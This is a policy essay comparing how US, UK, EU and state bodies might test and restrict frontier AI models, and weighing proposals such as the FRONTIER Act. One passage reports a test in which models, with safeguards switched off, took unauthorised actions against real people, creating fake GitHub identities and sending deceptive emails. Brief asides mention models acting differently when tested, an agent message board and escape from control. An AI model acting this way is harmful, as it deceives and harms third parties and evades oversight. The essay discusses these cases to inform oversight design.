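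It is also unclear how voluntary the scheme is. The administration separately made Anthropic suspend access to one of its models in a dispute over export controls, and later lifted the restrictions. That may make companies more reluctant to refuse a request. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", though it has no published conditions or appeal procedure.

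### The NSA as judge and user

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the NSA has both the authority and the expertise to catch a mistake.

Combining the two jobs isn't unusual. The NRC writes its own guidance on digital controls and then applies it. But Duke Energy could read that guidance and argue with the staff about it, and outside experts reviewed the NRC's whole approach. The NSA's benchmark is secret, so outsiders can't review it in the same way. That secrecy does more harm than combining the jobs, because outsiders would normally notice a badly designed test.

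The NSA also wants to use the models itself. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency is already trying out versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The officer who designates covered models also leads Cyber Command, whose operators break into foreign networks, so he could be tempted to hold a useful model back from others or to go easy on a company whose help he needs. There is no public evidence that either has happened. A civilian body would not have this conflict of interest, and Representative Lori Trahan argues that the work belongs in one, "where it can be seen and questioned".

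The case for the NSA is that it already has the staff, security clearances and computers needed to judge a model's hacking ability. The work requires people who have broken into well-defended networks. Some of what they know about foreign attackers is secret, so they need clearances, which take months to obtain. They also need computers secure enough that a company would leave its most valuable product on them. The NSA had also gathered its AI security work into one centre in 2023, as Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says* describes. Given how slowly DHS filled its cyber posts, building an equivalent team elsewhere would probably have taken years longer than the order's 60-day deadline allowed.

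Testers have good reason to keep their questions secret. If a hacking test were published, developers would know what to train for, and attackers could get ideas from it. Those risks don't explain why the framework, the criteria for trusted partners or the number of models tested should also be secret.

Hacking is also the only danger the order's benchmark covers. The NSA's expertise does little to help determine whether a model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. A much smaller organisation is mainly responsible for that work in the United States.

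### CAISSI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up inside NIST after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. NIST had a long record in measurement and no history of regulating anyone. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release (NIST 2024).

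Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, though its work changed less than its name. In May 2026 the centre added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It received its present name that autumn, after Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the order.

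In April, the centre was one of the few parts of the government with access to Mythos. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) lists it alongside the NSA. CISA, which now shares responsibility for the hacking benchmark, had no access. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department were already arguing over who should test models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). For cyber tests, the June order largely settled the dispute in the NSA's favour and gave NIST a consultative role.

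A week later the White House told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. NIST (2026) still released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July and the Kimi K3 results six days later. In late 2026 the centre was also asking for comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. The releases that NIST lists since June include no new review of an American company's model, although American models appear in the Kimi K3 report for comparison. Outsiders therefore learn much less about the weaknesses of the products most Americans use than about those of products made in China.

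Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to reverse the policy. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises the NSA's cyber expertise and argues that the NSA and CAISI should work together, with CAISI publishing what it can so that other researchers can build on it. The two cooperate to some extent. In October, the NSA's AI security centre and CAISI were among the agencies that issued joint guidance on handling AI incidents (NSA, 2026).

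The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He left after three months, even though the White House had been giving the centre's testing more weight, as Johnson reported in the trade publication CyberScoop. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head on 21 July, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). He still held both jobs in November.

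*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the allocation would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computing. The centre's careers page describes small teams of engineers, scientists and security experts in Washington and San Francisco.

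The same report, citing two anonymous former government officials, says the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress a finding that embarrassed an AI company. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

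The second view has some merit, because a centre with $10 million and an acting head has little to lose from attention. Its formal distance from the White House also gave it little protection, since the president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time and no statute establishes the centre. But CAISI can't order a company to do anything, so its influence depends on companies and the public believing its findings. It could lose that trust if the White House controlled what it published. Funding would make up for the lost distance only if the centre kept the right to publish.

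### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute spends roughly $80 million a year, about eight times as much as its American counterpart, CAISI. It grew out of a task force that the government set up in 2023, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025.

The task force hired researchers from AI companies and universities and let them work much as they had before. The institute has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000 a year, well above ordinary civil service pay but far below what the leading companies offer. Its funding also pays for computing time and specialists, so it can test models for biological and chemical misuse as well as hacking.

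The institute has no legal power to demand a model or delay a release. Companies give it access because they want the results, and because cooperation may help prevent regulation. The access can still be very good. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with some cyber safeguards switched off and a live internet connection. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there.

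The institute let a dangerous test reach the outside world and did not catch the behaviour early enough. It has since begun building new network controls and real-time monitoring. But it disclosed the failure, including how many of the actions each company's model took. A testing body that depends on the goodwill of the companies that supply its models has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, so the disclosure is some evidence of independence.

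The institute's position is less secure than that record suggests. Its parent department also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and in 2025 it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A minister could cut the institute's budget or change its priorities without Parliament amending any law. If a company withdrew its access, the institute could only complain or test the model after release, like everyone else.

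### The EU's AI Office

The European Union, by contrast, began with legal powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that today's leading models exceed. The developer must tell the European Commission about such a model, test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office oversees these duties.

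The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them for the first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as Enterprise DNA (2026) notes. It can now take the following steps:

1. Demand documents and test results from the developer.
2. Evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
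3. Require the developer to reduce a risk.
4. Restrict the model in the EU, or order the developer to withdraw it.

The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

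These powers would have been very useful to the ferry regulator in the invented case at the start, but the Office still needs people who can find the fault. It had about 125 staff in 2025, many of them lawyers, policy officials and people who promote the use of AI in Europe, and only some work on the safety of the most advanced models. The Commission mostly pays on fixed scales, which makes it hard to compete for researchers, so it has tried to fill the gap with outside experts. It set aside about €9 million for contractors to help build tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and it has a panel of independent scientists who can alert it to a risky model.

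Cohen and Levinthal's warning about bought-in expertise applies here. A contractor can deliver a good test for biological risk, but officials must decide whether a poor result justifies taking a product away from millions of users. The company's lawyers would contest a withdrawal, and the Office would have to defend it in court.

Most of the developers concerned are American, so the Office has less reason than the US government to favour them as national champions. But it is not an independent agency, and it answers to commissioners who also handle trade talks with the United States and want Europe to catch up in AI. The Office's reach also depends largely on the European market. A company can keep a model for internal use in California, or launch it in Europe months later than elsewhere, and the people exposed to it in the meantime get little protection from European law.

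### Where three American states put the work

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This last duty is unusual because it covers models that nobody outside the company can use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

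The Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires and hosts the state's cybersecurity centre. It is a sensible place to send an urgent warning, since it is open at all hours and its staff know whom to call, but it was not set up to test AI models. If a company claims in its summary that an internal model poses little risk, the office has few people who could tell whether the tests behind that claim were any good. The state's technology department has the separate task of recommending updates to the law's definitions each year.

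New York's RAISE Act assigns oversight to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. From January 2027, large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The department has enforced cybersecurity rules for financial companies since 2017, so it has examiners who know how to question a company about its computer systems. It has little experience with frontier models, but a dedicated office, which California's arrangement lacks, gives newly hired specialists a place to work together. As in California, the attorney general brings cases against violators.

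Illinois relies more on private expertise. Its law, which takes effect in 2027, was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). State officials would receive an outsider's judgement without employing a testing team, though someone in the state government would still have to be able to recognise a poor audit. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will have the same divided loyalties as Boeing's unit members.

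### Who could stop a dangerous model

The table rates these bodies on the four things an overseer needs.

| Body | Legal power | Information | Technical judgement | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Can label a model but not block it | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Strong on hacking, little on other dangers | Weak: uses the models it judges |
| CAISSI | None | Voluntary agreements with at least five companies | Good but very small | Weak: acting head, restricted publication |
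| UK AI Security Institute | None | Voluntary, sometimes with safeguards switched off | Strong across several dangers | Moderate: publishes, but inside a ministry seeking investment |
| EU AI Office | Strong within the EU | Can compel it | Growing, with much of it bought in | Moderate: part of the Commission |
| State agencies | Fines for breaking reporting and safety duties | Required reports, plus audits in Illinois | Little so far | Fairly good, though states also compete for AI companies |

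Suppose a developer finds, shortly before release, that its new model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, but releases it anyway. The NSA's hacking benchmark would not detect the problem. CAISI or the British institute might, if the company had given them the model, and could urge the company to wait. California could seek a $1 million penalty if the company had broken its own published framework, which is a small sum for a company of that size. The EU's AI Office could order the model off the European market once its staff had gathered enough evidence. The US administration would have to find another law to use, as it did with export controls against Anthropic.

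## Competing designs for AI oversight

No American agency has clear legal power to keep a dangerous frontier model off the market, and the framework for the main federal review was still secret in mid-October 2026 (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Politicians, academics and AI companies have proposed many replacements, nearly all based on one of four designs: expert units in existing regulators, a new agency, a shared expert pool, or a supervised industry body.

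### Equipping existing regulators

In May 2023, after a Senate hearing that included calls for a new AI agency, IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, urged Congress to make "every agency an AI agency" instead. In The Hill's *Why a single AI regulator just won’t work*, Montgomery argued that AI harms people when somebody uses it, so rules should cover particular uses rather than the technology itself. A new AI agency would have to learn how railways work, which the Federal Railroad Administration already knows. IBM has an interest in this approach because it sells AI and rules about uses fall largely on its customers, but that interest doesn't make the point about railways wrong.

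CSET's researchers also favor teaching AI to experts in each field. In their essay for the CFR, they call AI systems "just tools" and observe that most of the places where people use them already have a regulator. For example, a nuclear reactor inspector who has taken a course in machine learning can ask whether a model's training data covered an old type of pump, but an AI researcher might not know that the plant has one.

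Placing AI expertise in existing bodies works well for narrow products such as a program that reads X-rays. It works less well for general-purpose models, because a short course won't teach a reactor inspector how to check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. A sector regulator also wouldn't be in a position to catch an accident during a developer's own testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

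*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes relying on existing agencies. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels for models and the safeguards each level requires, much as health officials set biosafety levels for laboratories. They would have six months to publish the levels. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading AI companies, with full access to models during development.

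On-site examiners could have learned about OpenAI's message board while the agents were still using it. But the framework doesn't specify which agency would employ them. Examiners who spend years inside a company may also come to defer to it, as bank supervisors in New York did before the financial crisis.

### Founding an AI agency

The law professor Ryan Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in 2014, citing NHTSA's need to borrow NASA engineers for the Toyota investigation. He thought agencies were struggling separately with the same technology. The commission would at first have advised them without writing rules, so despite its name it was closer to a shared pool of experts.

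Recent proposals go further. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for a body like the NRC. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) proposed a five-member commission, which would deliberate more and hear more points of view than a single director. Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, wants it to be able to investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. Courts could review its rules and fines, and it would generally have to weigh costs against benefits.

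A single new agency could follow the same AI model through banks, hospitals and power stations, and could examine it before any of them used it. The agency would also have no older mission competing for its attention, an advantage that helped the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau do more for borrowers than its predecessors had.

Sunstein calls the proposal "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative" and leaves open whether the commission should license AI companies. The licensing decision matters more than the number of commissioners. Without licensing power, an AI commission would lack the feature that makes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission powerful, because a developer could release a model while the staff were still testing it.

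Montgomery objected that a new agency would take years to create and would add another layer of approval. Sunstein's timetable is much faster, with a report on AI's dangers due within 90 days of the commission's creation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took longer than that to open, even though it inherited staff. Congress could save some time by transferring specialists from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but there are too few of them to staff a commission.

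Sunstein also concedes that Congress probably can't protect the commissioners from dismissal by the president, and suggests that a president could publicly promise to dismiss them only for good cause. No court could enforce that promise, and it would not bind the next president.

### A shared expert pool

Montgomery's article included a proposal for an AI Center of Competence, which would help agencies understand the technology but leave regulation to them. It could sit in the General Services Administration, which manages offices and purchasing for the rest of the government, or in the White House science office.

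A shared pool makes efficient use of scarce AI specialists. Suppose twelve regulators each need two specialists on average but six in their busiest month. If each hires for its busiest month, they need 12 × 6 = 72 in total. If the busy months fall at different times, a pool of 36 would exceed their average combined need of 12 × 2 = 24 by 50%. The specialists would also see problems from many fields and have colleagues who could check their work.

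The saving disappears if every regulator needs help at once, as would happen if a widely used model had a fault. Each of the twelve would ask for six people, and the pool would have only half as many as they needed. Relying on one pool therefore creates its own risk of common-cause failure, and the remedy is for each regulator to keep a few specialists.

CAISSI is the obvious candidate, but no statute establishes it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish it in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

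A pool also has no power of its own, so regulators can ignore it and developers can refuse it access. Congress could require developers to submit their models, but that might achieve little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan under which the centre must evaluate each model before release but can't block it, and the developer may release it if the centre misses a deadline. If the centre had too few staff to finish on time, developers could release models before they had been fully evaluated. A better rule would extend the deadline when a developer submits its model late, and would require regulators to answer the pool's warnings in writing.

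### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. Independent technical experts would run it under federal supervision, and the industry would pay for its staff and computing. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Submission would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan.

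Its supporters argue that the companies have most of the experts, and that an industry-funded body could pay competitive salaries and update its tests as quickly as models change. They also want predictable treatment from the government after its export-control dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI had changed a model at officials' request before releasing it, and both companies thought the government had overreacted.

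A similar plan had already reached the White House. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. In July it was unclear how the body would be funded, what it would test and what the SEC would do. The SEC can supervise FINRA because it understands securities, but without its own AI specialists it would have to rely on what the industry body told it, like the agency in McCarty's model.

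Three former or current policy specialists on AI, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, consider the FINRA form reasonable but raise five unresolved questions in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*:

- Independence: companies would pay for their own evaluations, as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 crisis. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, but critics still worry that the public members' own interests will change.
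- National security: the body would produce secret findings and have early access to every leading model, so foreign spies would target it.
- Legitimacy: allied governments may not accept an American industry body's verdicts, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
- Access and talent: the body can judge only what companies show it, and most people who can test these models work for companies.
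- Measurement: nobody has settled how to test a frontier model, and a certificate may go out of date when the model changes.

A public agency would face the last three problems too, and the NSA already faces the second. The distinctive problem is industry money. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would separate writing standards from testing, and fund the standards entirely from outside the industry. Companies would instead fund shared testing equipment. This would remove the most direct financial influence, though the people writing the standards might still hope to work for an AI company later.

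### What happened to self-regulation in securities

FINRA's history suggests that such a body may not stay as Congress designed it. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the government gradually took over. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", ready but preferably unused. Congress later applied the same approach to trading outside the exchanges, which led to FINRA's predecessor.

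Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the exchanges' rules and to enforce the law itself. Courts have since added limits on self-regulation. In a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found at an early stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC reviewed the decision. Expulsion can close a company because few brokers can do business without FINRA membership.

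An AI body that could block a model's release would have similar power. Courts might object that a private organisation was exercising public authority if the government supervised it loosely, but close supervision would bring the hearings and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

The Cato essay proposes several small private bodies, each under an existing agency. One for hacking might answer to CISA, and one for biological dangers to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISSI would decide which models they covered and set minimum tests. The private bodies would develop standards and carry out audits. A federal agency would make any decision to impose a penalty or block a release, or at least review it promptly.

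Dividing the powers this way is sensible and would help with the constitutional problem. But the essay is too confident about the supervisors, since CISA has lost much of its workforce. Companies might also look for the most lenient body, a danger the essay accepts. And none of the bodies might be responsible for a fault that involved neither hacking nor biology.

### Standards and audits

The law professor Stavros Gadinis does not want any federal official to hold the central role. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues that after the Supreme Court's June decision, the president could dismiss the head of any new AI agency at will. Gadinis writes that by September the Treasury's industry body was to report to a Treasury official, so it would have the same weakness.

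Gadinis points out that companies already do much of what a regulator would ask for. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models at four companies. But companies lack a common written standard and outside auditors who check that each company has met it.

An example comes from accounting, where professional bodies founded a committee in London in 1973 to write international standards. For 25 years it was in effect a club, and the US SEC refused to recognise its rules until the committee changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time members who cut their ties to firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. In 2009 securities regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but not over its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now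 require them.

Accounting also shows the limits of this design. Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor approved misleading accounts, and Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board, overseen by the SEC, to inspect auditors. Accounting standards have force because governments require companies to follow them, so AI standards would still need a law and an official to enforce it. An accountant can also check a company's books against its bank statements, but an AI auditor has no equally reliable record for checking whether a model is safe.

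Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, accepts a role for private auditors but thinks the government must go first. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no private market for this auditing exists yet, so public examiners should do it and gradually hand it over to private firms if competent ones appear. Another ARI document proposes letting developers choose an accredited verifier but also making them accept audits that the government assigns. A verifier that was lenient with its client would then risk being contradicted by an auditor the client had not chosen.

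### The bills before Congress

The bills in Congress mix these designs. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It combines an official in the Commerce Department with private verifiers whom that official licenses. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each higher tier also has the duties of those below it:

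| Tier | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or begun to | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly outside audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
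| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time |

The computing threshold in *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is ten times the European one. The bill counts a company's spending over three years, including spending on security and evaluation, so a company close to a threshold could move up a tier by testing its models more.

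The verifier judges whether a company's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is lenient for a model with large expected benefits, and there is no agreed way to measure the benefits or the risk. The company also picks and pays its verifier, much as Boeing picked the members of its certification unit. Because this could compromise the verifiers' independence, the bill requires GAO to report on it each year.

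A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model, even one that a company used only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on new findings, and the developer could challenge either. Penalties for violations would be up to $10 million a day, which is around 12 per cent of daily revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion a year.

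Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary for AI security would write the main rules within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticised the July text for doing little to set up an organisation for this work. A revision in November 2026 places the specialists in an Office of AI Security within the Commerce Department, but the office will have to hire them faster than Britain's building regulator hired its reviewers.

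Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That month, ten members from both parties urged House leaders to act on AI bills immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

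On 19 November three other representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, fines and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The proposal resembles the FRONTIER Act on these points, but the two differ sharply on state regulation. The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections, while the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop them from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits, transparency and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would give companies a single set of rules, but it would leave the public with no state regulator to fall back on if the federal office proved weak.

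Other proposals put the power elsewhere:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a model, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). This conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, which makes the commerce secretary's orders the only federal way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.
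- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give testing to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and experience of secret research. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* expects critics to ask why an energy agency should approve AI models.
- Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable care, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).
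- Senator Maria Cantwell wants mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, as Stiffler (2026) reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats take the majority that month, as Dille (2026) noted in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*.

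### One fault under four designs

A hypothetical case shows the practical differences. A nuclear plant uses a frontier model to plan maintenance, and several hospitals use the same model to list the tests their patients need. After the developer updates the model, it sometimes treats scheduled tasks as finished. The plant misses a test of an emergency generator and a hospital misses a blood test for a patient taking a dangerous drug, but at each site the mistake looks like a clerical error.

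| Design | Who notices | Who can compel access | Who understands the fault | Who can order a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators | NRC inspectors and hospital staff, separately | The NRC at the plant; the FDA if the hospital tool counts as a medical device | Each regulator knows the danger in its field, but may not trace it to the model | Each regulator, for the uses it controls |
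| New agency | The agency, if users have to report faults | The agency, from the developer | Its AI specialists, though they need the NRC to explain the generator | The agency can make the developer repair or withdraw the model |
| Shared expert pool | Pool staff, once both regulators ask for help | The regulators at their own sites; the developer can refuse | Pool staff and the regulators' engineers together | The regulators, but only for their own fields |
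| Supervised industry body | The developer, from customers' complaints | The body, under its membership rules | Its engineers know the model but not the plant or the ward | The body can suspend approval, probably after government review |

Noticing a fault is the hardest step in oversight. Suppose each regulator investigates after five similar reports. If the NRC receives two and the FDA receives four, neither investigates, even though the six reports together exceed the threshold. A shared register of AI faults would solve this under any of the designs and would cost far less than a new agency.

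Tests before release might not help with a model that confuses "scheduled" with "done", because Hassabis's plan would test for dangerous abilities and this model has none. The FRONTIER Act as introduced probably would not cover it either. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and escape from human control. A missed generator test would not meet this definition, even if it contributed to an accident that killed fifty people.

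Ordering a change also needs care. Withdrawing the model would stop the fault everywhere, but hospitals that depend on it might miss more tests without it. The agency giving the order would need to know how each user could cope, and sector regulators are most likely to know that. It would work best if an AI agency could compel the developer to act and a sector regulator could tell the agency how urgent the repair was.

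### Where the camps disagree

Supporters of existing regulators mostly believe that the danger comes from how people use a model, while supporters of a new body mostly believe it comes from the model itself. The first group tends to have in mind something like a scheduling fault, which is harmless in a program that plans office parties but serious in a reactor. The second tends to think of a model that can help a beginner grow a virus. Such a model is dangerous whatever its developer sells it for, and no regulator will be supervising the criminal who uses it.

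An article in Lawfare similarly distinguishes the development of models, which it treats as a national matter, from many decisions about their use, which can be local. This distinction is useful for dividing legal powers, but information still has to pass between those who oversee development and those who oversee use. In the invented case, the fault began with the developer, and the harm occurred at the plant and the hospital.

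The camps also disagree about whether a government can build enough expertise. The Cato essay argues that it should not try to reproduce what the companies know. But the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers, and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Ten examiners for each developer, at the $250,000 a year assumed earlier for CAISSI, would cost $12.5 million a year before computing costs. Finding and keeping fifty qualified examiners is therefore a bigger obstacle than money.

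Finally, they differ over whether to trust AI companies or the president less. ARI (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that the government, not AI companies, must set binding standards, because companies had hidden incidents and released harmful products. Gadinis worries more about a president who can dismiss the regulator. Both dangers are real, but they call for different safeguards. A law could include public examiners and compulsory access to guard against the companies, as well as published results and outside standard-setters to guard against the president.
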